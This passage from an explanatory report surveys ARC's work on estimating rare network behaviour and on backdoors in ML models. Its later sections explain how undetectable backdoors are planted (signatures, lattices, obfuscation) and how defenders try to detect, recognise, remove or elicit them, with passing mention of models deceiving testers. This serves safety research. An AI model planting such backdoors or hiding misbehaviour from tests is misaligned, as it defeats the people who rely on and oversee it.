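As printed, however, the conjecture is about networks with n inputs and n outputs, for which the property is not rare. Each of the 2^n possible inputs has a 2^(−n) chance of giving an all-negative output, so about 37% of random networks would have the property, as with the circuit that leaves n bits alone. V would have to accept all of them, so it could not reject 99% of random networks. Aaronson's later survey of alignment problems uses 2n inputs and n outputs, which brings the chance that a random network has the property back down to about e^(−2^n).

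Dunbar and Aaronson also note that their networks are less random than reversible circuits. They cite a 2025 theorem showing that the dependence between the outputs of a random reversible circuit is exponentially small. For their own networks, they show only that the dependence shrinks polynomially, and making it exponentially small might require exponentially wide layers. Their results rely on an approximation from physics-style theories of deep learning. Because the networks are untrained, the results don't close the gap between the conjecture and trained networks.

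They say they are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. In his survey, Aaronson praises the original question and says that either answer would reveal something about the prospects for understanding networks from their weights. He is sceptical that the answer is yes, and guesses that when a network does have the unlikely property, the reason will by default be completely inscrutable.

Dunbar and Aaronson suggest that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That seems too strong, because the first condition covers every circuit with the property. A few contrived families could make the conjecture false even if ordinary circuits and the networks that training produces were all explainable.

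### Raising the 99%

In another follow-up, de Bona asks how far the 99% could be raised. A false alarm here is a circuit that lacks property P but that V accepts when given some advice. Every false alarm has a short certificate, consisting of that advice and an input that violates P. Deciding whether C is a false alarm is therefore in NP, and de Bona uses this to translate C efficiently into another circuit, f(C), that lacks P exactly when C is a false alarm.

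If C has property P, it is not a false alarm, so f(C) also has P. A stricter verifier can therefore require advice for both C and f(C) without rejecting any circuit that has P. It rejects a false alarm C whenever no advice works for f(C), and it can repeat the process to reject more false alarms.

To guarantee progress, de Bona assumes that each round can catch at least a fixed share of the remaining false alarms. If the share were a tenth, 44 rounds would reduce false alarms from 1% of the circuits that lack property P to 0.01%. But each round can raise the running time to a higher power, so the method does not reach zero false alarms in polynomial time. If it did, it would show that NP = coNP.

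Hilton found the stronger conjecture plausible and said that deriving it without the extra assumption would not much reduce his confidence in the original. He did not see why the assumption should be true. De Bona thinks the assumption is reasonable and was inclined to believe that the conjecture is false.

### What it would take to settle the question

ARC suspects that nobody can supply the proof the UK AI Security Institute has asked for, even if the conjecture is true. ARC thinks the conjecture would probably be independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P purely by luck. ARC does think somebody could find a specific verifier that very probably works. For ARC's purposes, this might be more useful than a proof that some unknown verifier exists, because the specific verifier would be a step towards a formal language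 for heuristic arguments.

The conjecture would also be very hard to refute. If NP = coNP, it is true, because a verifier could then recognise exactly the circuits that have property P, and almost no random circuit has it. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, which implies that some problems in NP have no efficient algorithm.

Presenting a family of circuits and proving that they all have property P would not be enough to refute the conjecture either, because the proof would itself be a reason that a verifier could accept as advice. A refutation would have to show indirectly that every verifier misses some circuit that has P. A more realistic goal is a refutation that assumes an unproved but widely believed statement, such as the security of a cryptographic scheme.

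Searches found no proof or refutation of the conjecture by people or AI systems as of 6 December 2026, and ARC's list of posts in November mentioned neither.

ARC has meanwhile turned to a related principle that it can test on one type of network at a time. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the coincidence can be as small as a circuit outputting 1 on 49% of its inputs when a simple estimate predicts 50%. ARC expects a structural reason for any gap too large to be luck, and wants an algorithm that uses that reason to estimate the output at least as accurately as random sampling would in the same time.

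## Estimating a network's behaviour without relying on samples

Suppose an automatic checker labels an AI system's output catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent, so all three hold for one input in 10^18. A tester who ran the system on random inputs would need about 10^18 runs to see one case. Someone who knew the conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

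ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses this example to explain why understanding a network's structure could beat testing it. The advantage depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visiting physicist compares the approach to engineers' risk assessments for nuclear plants and aircraft, which also multiply the probabilities of separate failures.

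ARC wants developers to use such estimates in training, adjusting a model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. They wouldn't have to find an input that causes one. The plan also needs a checker that the model can't fool, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

### Rare outputs in small language models

*Low-probability estimation* is ARC's name for estimating how often a model produces outputs too rare to find by sampling. Open Philanthropy later included this problem in its 2025 call. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight sources of random inputs, such as hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model outputting one particular token (a word or part of a word) next.

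To find the true frequencies, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They picked 256 tokens that the model chose between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would rarely have produced the token even once.

Two of the methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare event more common, then weights each input to correct for the change. An input made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a case. One method adjusted the distribution separately at each position in the input. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, favouring those that gave the token a high score.

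The other two methods used *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the network's internal signals and uses it to estimate how often the network would produce the token. The better method split the signals just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It treated the parts as independent and paired every first part with every second part, so 65,000 runs gave about 4 billion artificial cases. The estimate was the share of these cases in which the model would choose the token.

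Both importance sampling methods did better than both activation methods. The simpler activation method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that the better activation method may be biased because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, but treating them as independent would allow x to be 0 while x² is 1, which is impossible.

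Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation methods because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare event. They give the example of a model that outputs a 256-bit hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash as 1 in 2^256 is easy. Training against an importance sampling estimate would also amount to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them.

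The hash example shows that search can fail where a simple calculation works. But the calculation assumes that the hash function has no relevant structure, whereas a trained model has a great deal. The experiments were also very different from the failures that worry ARC, since a developer could simply block a dangerous token. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, ARC has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

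### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC proposed the *matching sampling principle*, which sets a standard for estimators that use a network's structure. Let M be a network with weights θ that takes two inputs, c and x. The task is to estimate M's average output over random x for a given c. ARC's principle is that every network architecture has an estimator, and every θ has an explanation π of at most proportional length, such that for every tolerance ε:

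1. The estimator takes at most about as long as running M on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random c, is at most ε² times the average variance of M's output over x.
3. The estimator is mechanistic.

Averaging M's output over 1/ε² random inputs would meet the first two conditions but not the third. For ε = 0.01, this means 10,000 runs.

If the estimator had to answer only one question about M, π could simply contain the answer. The input c prevents this, because π has no room for the answers to every possible c and so has to contain something more general.

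*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on ARC's work, separates three versions of the problem. In the average-case version, the weights are random, so there is no learned structure and the estimator needs no explanation. In the worst-case version, the weights can be anything, but the estimator receives the best possible explanation. In the third version, the network is trained, and an algorithm has to build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe would easily justify doubling the computation.

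ARC aims only to match sampling, because some facts have no useful explanation. Suppose a circuit depends only on its first 10 input bits, and its outputs for the 1,024 possible settings look like coin tosses. A mechanistic estimator with time to check 512 settings can use those results and assume that half of the remaining outputs are 1. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC expects much larger gains than this for trained networks because they have more structure.

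The principle implies that it would be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, as Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). (Gabriel Wu, who wrote the 2024 paper with Hilton, is a different person.) The intuition is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. Like the no-coincidence conjecture, this assumes that the relevant structure has a manageable explanation.

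### What counts as mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimator must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. If a model makes few errors on 100 random inputs, that is not enough to show that it makes few errors in general. The rule also covers parts of the model, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs is not enough to show that they are correlated in general.

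ARC illustrates the rule with the Liouville function λ, which is +1 if a number has an even count of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if the count is odd. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 gives +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gives −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the roughly one billion numbers up to 2^30.

Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and get +1 for 480 of them and −1 for 520. The values add up to −40, so a sampling estimator returns −40/1,000, or −0.04. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's value can't be used to predict another's. Its first estimate is 0, and the checks change that estimate only for the 1,000 numbers checked, so it returns −40/2^30, or about −0.00000004.

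If λ behaves like a coin toss, the true average is probably within about 0.00003 of 0, and the mechanistic estimate is much better. But if λ were +1 for 60% of numbers, the mechanistic estimator would still estimate that share at 50.01% after a million checks. ARC acknowledges that such an estimator could perform terribly, but argues that if the independence assumption is wrong, somebody could give the estimator an argument that accounts for the failure.

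The rule therefore guards against a model that behaves well whenever people test it, but it also makes the estimator depend heavily on its assumptions. With sampling, we can at least learn that an assumption about ordinary inputs is wrong, even if we don't know why.

The estimator may still choose at random which cases to examine. In 2025 ARC suggested that a rough way to tell whether an algorithm is mechanistic is to check whether it avoids random sampling, but noted that this was not entirely correct.

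ARC also wants to break a network into pieces that can be analysed separately without missing deception. Individual neurons don't meet this requirement, because deception can arise from how they interact even if no single neuron can produce it. ARC therefore looks for pieces that are both simple and, as far as anyone can tell, uncorrelated. Many of its estimators add up such pieces.

### Cumulant propagation

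ARC's main mechanistic method works on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies an activation function such as ReLU. The method calculates how the distribution of signals changes from one layer to the next.

Take two independent inputs x₁ and x₂ from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and another computes ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂). The calculation for this layer has two steps:

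1. Before ReLU, both signals have mean 0 and variance 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Their covariance is 0.6.
2. After ReLU, each signal has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and a variance of about 0.34. Their covariance is about 0.18.

So far the calculation is exact apart from rounding. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts one signal from the other and applies ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.18, or 0.32. If it were normally distributed, the neuron's average output would be about 0.23. The correct average is about 0.18. The difference is not normally distributed, partly because both signals are zero at once about 35% of the time.

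*Cumulants* are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. *Cumulant propagation* carries the cumulants up to some maximum order K forward through the network and returns the mean of the network's output.

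The method suits wide networks, which have many neurons in each layer. Each neuron in such a network adds up many weakly related signals, so the sum is close to normally distributed and the higher-order corrections are small. In narrow networks, a higher K can make the estimate worse. A higher K also requires more computation, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order ones and 4 billion fourth-order ones.

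Wu and colleagues had to calculate some cumulants, such as the variance of a single neuron, more precisely than others. The covariance of two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of one neuron does not, so errors in the variances don't shrink either. When they removed the extra precision and a related adjustment, the algorithm's error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

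### How it compares with sampling

For random MLPs of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes about n²/ε² steps to reach a mean squared error of ε², because each run takes about n² steps. Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm matches this. A second version stores the higher-order cumulants more compactly and takes about n/ε² steps when ε² is at most about 1/n². These bounds omit constant factors and apply to polynomial activation functions, although Wu and colleagues expect that they can extend them to others.

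The tests used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with the correct answers calculated from about 17 billion samples. For the same amount of computation, the faster version's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time. The current code spends most of its running time on minor operations.

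The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a final signal would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Their typical error was below 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, which are too small for that many samples to distinguish from zero. The method outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities fell to nearly 1 in 57 million. Importance sampling had beaten the activation methods in the language model experiments, but those networks were trained.

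Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stop being random as training proceeds. The Alignment Project helped fund their work.

ARC has similar results for averages of random products. One example is counting the solutions to a random 3-SAT formula, which is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". A condition on three different variables rules out an eighth of the possible true-or-false assignments. If we treat 40 conditions on 20 variables as independent, we expect 2^20 × (7/8)^40, or about 5,000, solutions. ARC's estimator improves on this by adding one condition at a time. After each step, it simplifies its description of the remaining assignments, keeping the information most likely to affect the final count.

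ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that this approach roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for random 3-SAT and for the probability that a random point lies on the right side of several random planes. ARC is still further from matching sampling for the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones, which counts the ways to pick a one from each row without reusing a column.

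### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as networks get deeper. They conjecture that their method's error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. With K = 3, making a network eight times deeper would then multiply the error by about 500.

In May 2026 ARC opened a contest to improve the method, with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning contests. Entrants write an algorithm that takes a random ReLU network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron. Any method may compete, including sampling. An entry's score on each network is

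(squared error in the final layer) × max(0.5, share of computing budget used),

and the lowest average score wins. An entry can therefore improve its score by using less computation, but only down to half the budget. As a starting point, entrants received a simple estimator based on mean propagation, which passes averages from layer to layer.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
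| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Budget, in ordinary runs of the network | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Prizes for the best scores | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic contribution | $10,000 | $20,000 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) describes the Phase 1 prizes. ARC awards the algorithmic prizes at its discretion, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state a preference for mechanistic methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC also encourages entrants to use language models, partly to see whether the models can make progress on a research problem with a clear score.

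ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling, but the best entries in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers made the networks wider and shallower in Phase 2 to help methods like cumulant propagation. This lowered the ratio of depth to width (L/n) from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where ARC's method had beaten sampling.

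The successful sampling methods did much more than run random inputs. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of published entries, describes several that used a carefully spaced set of about 66,000 inputs. In one team's tests, this set gave about a third of the squared error of random inputs. Another participant, Kellen Heraty, proved that for an idealised model of these networks, no fixed set of the same size with non-negative weights could improve on such a set by more than about 0.02%. Any large further gain therefore has to come from negative weights, information about the particular network or calculations that need less compute.

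The team that ran those tests also entered a mechanistic estimator, which compressed the fourth-order cumulants into a few numbers. Its final-layer error was 48% lower than that of ARC's fourth-order method, and it used about 1/200 of the compute. Its public score was still about 18 times worse than that of the team's sampling entry. The sampling entry also used the network's weights to calculate the distribution through the first nine layers, then used the result to correct the samples, which reduced its error by about 18%.

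These published entries may not be typical. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a participant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all without a public explanation.

One Phase 2 entrant combined an estimate based on covariances, weighted at 75%, with one based on sampling, weighted at 25%. The entrant's report, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gives a score about 25% better than its baseline while using 9% of the budget. Phase 2 closed on 17 October and winners were due on 15 November, but a search found no results published by 6 December 2026.

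Phase 1 shows that sampling is hard to beat on deep random networks, which ARC considers the easy case. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, because someone may still find a better mechanistic algorithm.

### Networks that have learned something

Training can make high-order cumulants the largest, so an estimator that ignores them may fail badly. In 2025 ARC studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. It found a way to describe the trained weights in an explanation π, and believed it could build π during training. The estimator must then use π to sum an infinite series, and ARC had only partly worked out how to do that efficiently.

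In a 2026 post, ARC suggests that explanations might take the form of compressed descriptions. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm could reproduce the game-playing network AlphaZero when given a random seed. That program would take far too long to run, so ARC imagines a series of longer programs that run faster. ARC admits that it still lacks a fully understood example with advice.

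Obfuscation could make it infeasible to find an explanation of a network's behaviour from its finished weights, so ARC plans to update the estimator's explanation as the model trains. If the model learned that a chemical would improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, the explanation would gain the same information, and the estimated probability of catastrophe would take it into account. This plan would not help somebody who receives only the finished weights.

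ARC says it is "very loosely correct" to describe its proposal as training a second model that happens to be honest. The ordinary network would still be necessary because developers choose its design for performance. They would probably use the mechanistic model to align that network before deploying it.

Matolcsi objected that ARC would need to decide how much to explain. A reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that ordinary training faces a similar problem. A network has too few parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, yet training finds useful general rules without anyone specifying them. This is a good reason to think the trade-off is manageable. However, ordinary training has a clear measure of success, which is how well the network predicts its data, and ARC has not yet found an equally workable one for explanations.

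### Real inputs

The theorems assume that inputs come from a known mathematical distribution, but nobody has a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. A mechanistic estimator can't deduce how often they want homework help rather than relationship advice. ARC allows sampling to learn about the inputs because, unless an attacker has poisoned them, they haven't been optimised to mislead anyone. Training, by contrast, has optimised the model to look good to people and may have taught it to mislead them.

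ARC would use real examples to estimate the distribution of inputs and then calculate the model's behaviour mechanistically. Suppose a sensor's readings follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and an alarm sounds when a reading is above 3. If the true mean is 0, the alarm should sound for about 1.35 readings in a thousand. With 1,000 readings, estimating this rate by counting alarms gives a typical error of 86% of the true rate. Estimating the mean from the same readings and then calculating the rate reduces the error to about 10%.

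The improvement comes from knowing that the readings follow a bell curve. If extreme readings were more common than the curve predicts, the calculation could be badly wrong. ARC acknowledges that it would need prior assumptions about real inputs. It suggests modelling those inputs as the output of a generative model, but has spent very little time on the problem.

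## Detecting and defending against backdoors

ARC hopes its estimators will reveal failures that samples miss. With a backdoor, someone may have chosen the failure precisely because samples will miss it. Suppose a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans, and worries that the seller can get any application approved by altering a few digits. The bank could attempt four tasks:

1. Detection: find out whether the model has a backdoor.
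2. Recognition: notice when an application contains a trigger.
3. Removal: stop the backdoor from working without finding it.
4. Elicitation: find inputs that set it off before putting the model to use.

Detection can be infeasible even when recognition or removal is easy, so a proof that one task is impossible doesn't settle the others.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure a model came from. The algorithm may have black-box access to the model or white-box access, which includes the weights.

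They proved three results, each of which depends on an unproved assumption:

| What the tester has | Models covered | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | Forging digital signatures |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier feature models, a simple kind of classifier | Lattice problems |
| Weights and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | The planted clique problem |

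A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Lattice problems involve finding short steps between points of a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions. The planted clique problem is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

In the black-box case, a tester cannot efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The results also limit what anyone can certify about a finished classifier. Even if a training algorithm always produced models robust to small input changes, someone could produce a model that no efficient test could distinguish from these but that the key holder could fool on every input.

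If the seller supplies only computing power, the bank can choose the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the seller ran the agreed algorithm. This doesn't help if the bank also relies on the seller's expertise. The UK AI Security Institute asks whether further training removes backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it, but left the question open for the ones that withstand white-box inspection.

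Quanta Magazine (2023) noted that the 2022 work was rigorous partly because it focused on relatively simple models. The UK institute observes that the lattice-based result needs a network with special algebraic structure, and asks for a more general method.

Three papers from 2026 make partial progress. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks in which the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. In these networks, whoever holds the backdoor key can change any input substantially while leaving the output almost the same.

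Even a tester with unlimited time could barely tell a network with this kind of backdoor from an honest one. If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, the statistical distance between the two kinds of network is roughly 1%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This is possible because honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but the dishonest trainer knows how to find them. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable needs no unproved assumption, but the claim that nobody else can find such pairs efficiently assumes that lattice problems are hard.

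The 2022 work did not address whether people without the key could fool the model just as well as someone with it. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues that they can in the lattice-based version, so that backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no special power.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to multilayer classifiers that have already been trained. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can detect a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data, a problem called Sparse PCA. The theorem compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise added to its weights, so it does not show that a backdoored model looks like one fresh from training. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also studies already trained image classifiers and, according to Bogdanov and colleagues,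 reports that its backdoors withstood several defences applied after training. These papers make progress on the institute's question, but no result covers networks in general.

### A game about recognising triggers

ARC chose to study recognition because detection can be infeasible. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define it through a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

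1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which pair it is.

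A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for random guessing.

The attacker must commit to f before the trigger x* is drawn at random. Suppose instead that the attacker sees x* first, and that every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input, its password. The attacker can then choose f to have password x* and f* to have some other random password, which removes an existing backdoor rather than inserting one. The defender can only guess which function it received, because in both cases it sees a function with a random password and an unrelated input.

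Suppose an alarm trips at or above a threshold temperature, and readings are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. The clean alarm's threshold is 500, and the attacker may change the alarm's response to at most ten readings, so ε is 1%. If the trigger is 700, the attacker has to raise the threshold past 700, which changes 201 readings and exceeds the limit. Only triggers from 490 to 509 allow a valid change, so a defender who always answers "clean" wins 99% of games.

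Now suppose the class also includes alarms with an exception for one reading. The attacker can silence the alarm at 700 and change nothing else. The defender can check how the alarm behaves on 50 random readings. There is a 95% chance that 700 is not among them, and the lowest reading that trips the alarm will usually be only a little above 500, which suggests that the alarm should trip at 700. It doesn't, so the defender reports a trigger. Repeating this with fresh readings and taking a majority vote makes the test reliable, except for a dozen or so readings just above 500.

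This defence stops working if the class is too flexible. The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every combination of outputs. For plain thresholds it is 1, because no threshold makes the alarm trip at 300 and stay silent at 700. Allowing one exception raises the VC dimension to 3. If the class contains every possible pattern of responses to the 1,000 readings, its VC dimension is 1,000. The attacker can then choose the clean pattern by tossing a coin for each reading, and reverse only the response to the trigger. The new pattern still looks random, so the defender can only guess.

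With unlimited computing power, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε)),

where Θ means up to a constant factor. The defender can be nearly certain of winning when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The sample has to be small enough to miss the readings the attacker changed, which limits it to fewer than about 1/ε examples, but large enough to learn from, which takes more examples than the VC dimension.

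### When the defender has limited computing power

The general strategy behind this theorem takes exponential time. But if a class is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can instead train the learner on examples labelled by the suspicious function, use it to predict the output on the suspicious input, and take a vote, as in the alarm example. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, as long as ε is below a limit that shrinks polynomially with the length of the input.

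The paper also proves that the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. No efficient defender can detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing, even when the clean and backdoored circuits differ on a single input. In the proof, the clean circuit's outputs look random to anyone without its key, so the defender cannot work out what the output on the trigger should have been. Obfuscation hides that the backdoored circuit treats one input separately.

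Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf with an answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, its inputs are random bits, and the attacker may change about one answer in a trillion (2^−40). A random input reaches a leaf at least 20 checks deep less than 0.1% of the time. The trigger reaches one leaf in the clean tree and another in the backdoored tree, and these leaves give different answers. Any input that reaches both leaves therefore also gets different answers from the two trees. To keep such inputs rare enough, the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 40. The clean leaf is almost certainly less than 20 deep, so the backdoored one must be deeper than 20. The defender can therefore run the tree once, without any learning, and flag an input if it needs 20 or more checks.

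ARC calls a defence like this "mechanistic" because it uses how the function computes its answer. This defence is hard to extend to other circuits. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats one possible approach, which is to look for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs. His formula differs from a clean one on exactly one input, yet on random inputs each of its gates receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time.

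The main open question is whether some natural class of functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Decision trees are efficiently defendable, but nobody knows whether they are efficiently learnable from random examples. Christiano and colleagues give a contrived example in a model where programs can consult a shared random function. Each function in their class behaves like a series of independent coin tosses, so the class is not efficiently learnable. Defence is trivial because any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, which leaves the attacker no valid backdoored function f* to choose. They conjecture that if one-way functions exist, there is a similar class of efficiently computable functions.

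Christiano and colleagues suggest logarithmic-depth circuits as a natural candidate. These circuits can't be learned efficiently if a problem related to factoring is hard, and the question is whether they can be defended efficiently. A search found no published answer as of 6 December 2026.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing the effects of a backdoor without first checking whether the model has one. Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 27 + 58, a user can pick a random number such as 40, then ask for 27 + 40 = 67, 58 − 40 = 18, and 67 + 18 = 85. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so a majority vote over many random choices is very unlikely to be wrong. The vote also defeats an attacker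 who corrupted only the answer to 27 + 58, because only two of the 100 possible random numbers (0 and 58) involve asking for that sum.

The same idea works for models that predict a number when the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender picks two random inputs on a straight line with the suspicious one, extrapolates from the model's predictions for that pair to the suspicious input, and takes the median estimate over many pairs. Each random input looks like ordinary data on its own, so an attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs can't control most of the pairs. The method needs no fresh data, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least about one example per input feature.

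But errors grow in proportion to the number of features. With 100 features, the proven bound guarantees that the defender's answer is within £10 only if the supplied model is accurate to within half a penny on most inputs. An improved version reduces this growth if the errors in the true data are random noise rather than introduced by an attacker. It also stops an attacker from systematically pushing a prediction up or down. For polynomial functions, errors grow faster, at a rate that depends on the degree.

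Goldwasser and colleagues can also replace a whole model in some cases. The inputs must be random strings of bits, and the true answers must be close to a weighted combination of a few strong parity patterns, each of which records whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. Functions of a few bits and shallow decision trees qualify. The defender uses the suspicious model only to find the patterns, then estimates their weights from fresh data, so the attacker has almost no influence on the new model.

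These guarantees hold however the attacker built the model, as long as the model is accurate on average and the true answers have a simple form. The bank can test accuracy with a small sample, but the assumption of a simple form is much harder to justify for a chatbot than for a calculator. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

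Their theory lets the attacker choose the trigger but not the distribution or the true answers, whereas in ARC's game the attacker chooses the distribution but not the trigger. Another proposed defence is to add random noise to an input and take the majority answer. An attacker can defeat this by corrupting the answers to everything near the trigger, a region that may be too small to affect the model's average accuracy.

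### Mitigation when the trainer is honest

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study a related problem in which the trainer is honest and the attacker only supplies difficult inputs. The defender can detect such an input and flag it, or mitigate it and possibly give a correct answer. The UK institute lists the paper among its readings on backdoors, but the theorems do not cover dishonest trainers.

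For classification, detection and mitigation can each provably be turned into the other. A defender who can mitigate a backdoor can compare the corrected answers with the model's and flag the input if they differ much. The comparison fails for tasks such as writing, where two good answers may have little in common.

Their main theorem describes an artificial generative task that allows mitigation but not detection. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to one input is itself a harder input. An attacker can therefore feed the model its own answers repeatedly until the input is too hard for the model. Encryption hides the level from any detector. A defender can still answer correctly after seeing some fresh data, but far less than was used in training. If the model was trained on a million examples, the defender would need on the order of a thousand.

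The theorem assumes the existence of three advanced cryptographic tools, which compute on encrypted data, give short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of what they prove, and sign messages. The task exists only to prove the separation, so it is weak evidence about jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training). The theorem does show that a system can handle bad inputs well even if it fails to detect them.

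### Finding the inputs that cause misbehaviour

The UK AI Security Institute, which calls elicitation "eliciting bad contexts", asks whether an AI system contains enough information to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously. Developers could use these situations in training to make it more like deployment.

Finding an input that triggers a backdoor is infeasible in the worst case. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built language models with backdoors that no efficient search can trigger, even with full access to the weights, if their cryptographic assumptions hold. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability. An inspector might therefore learn that a model has a backdoor without being able to find an input that activates it.

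In the institute's small-circuit model, researchers understand the top of a network but not the heuristic functions below it. This may not make elicitation easier, even though a small circuit has little room for cryptography. Suppose a model misbehaves only when three functions A, B and C all output 1. The top circuit is just two AND gates, which anyone can read. Recognition is easy because a monitor can watch the three outputs and stop the model when all of them are 1.

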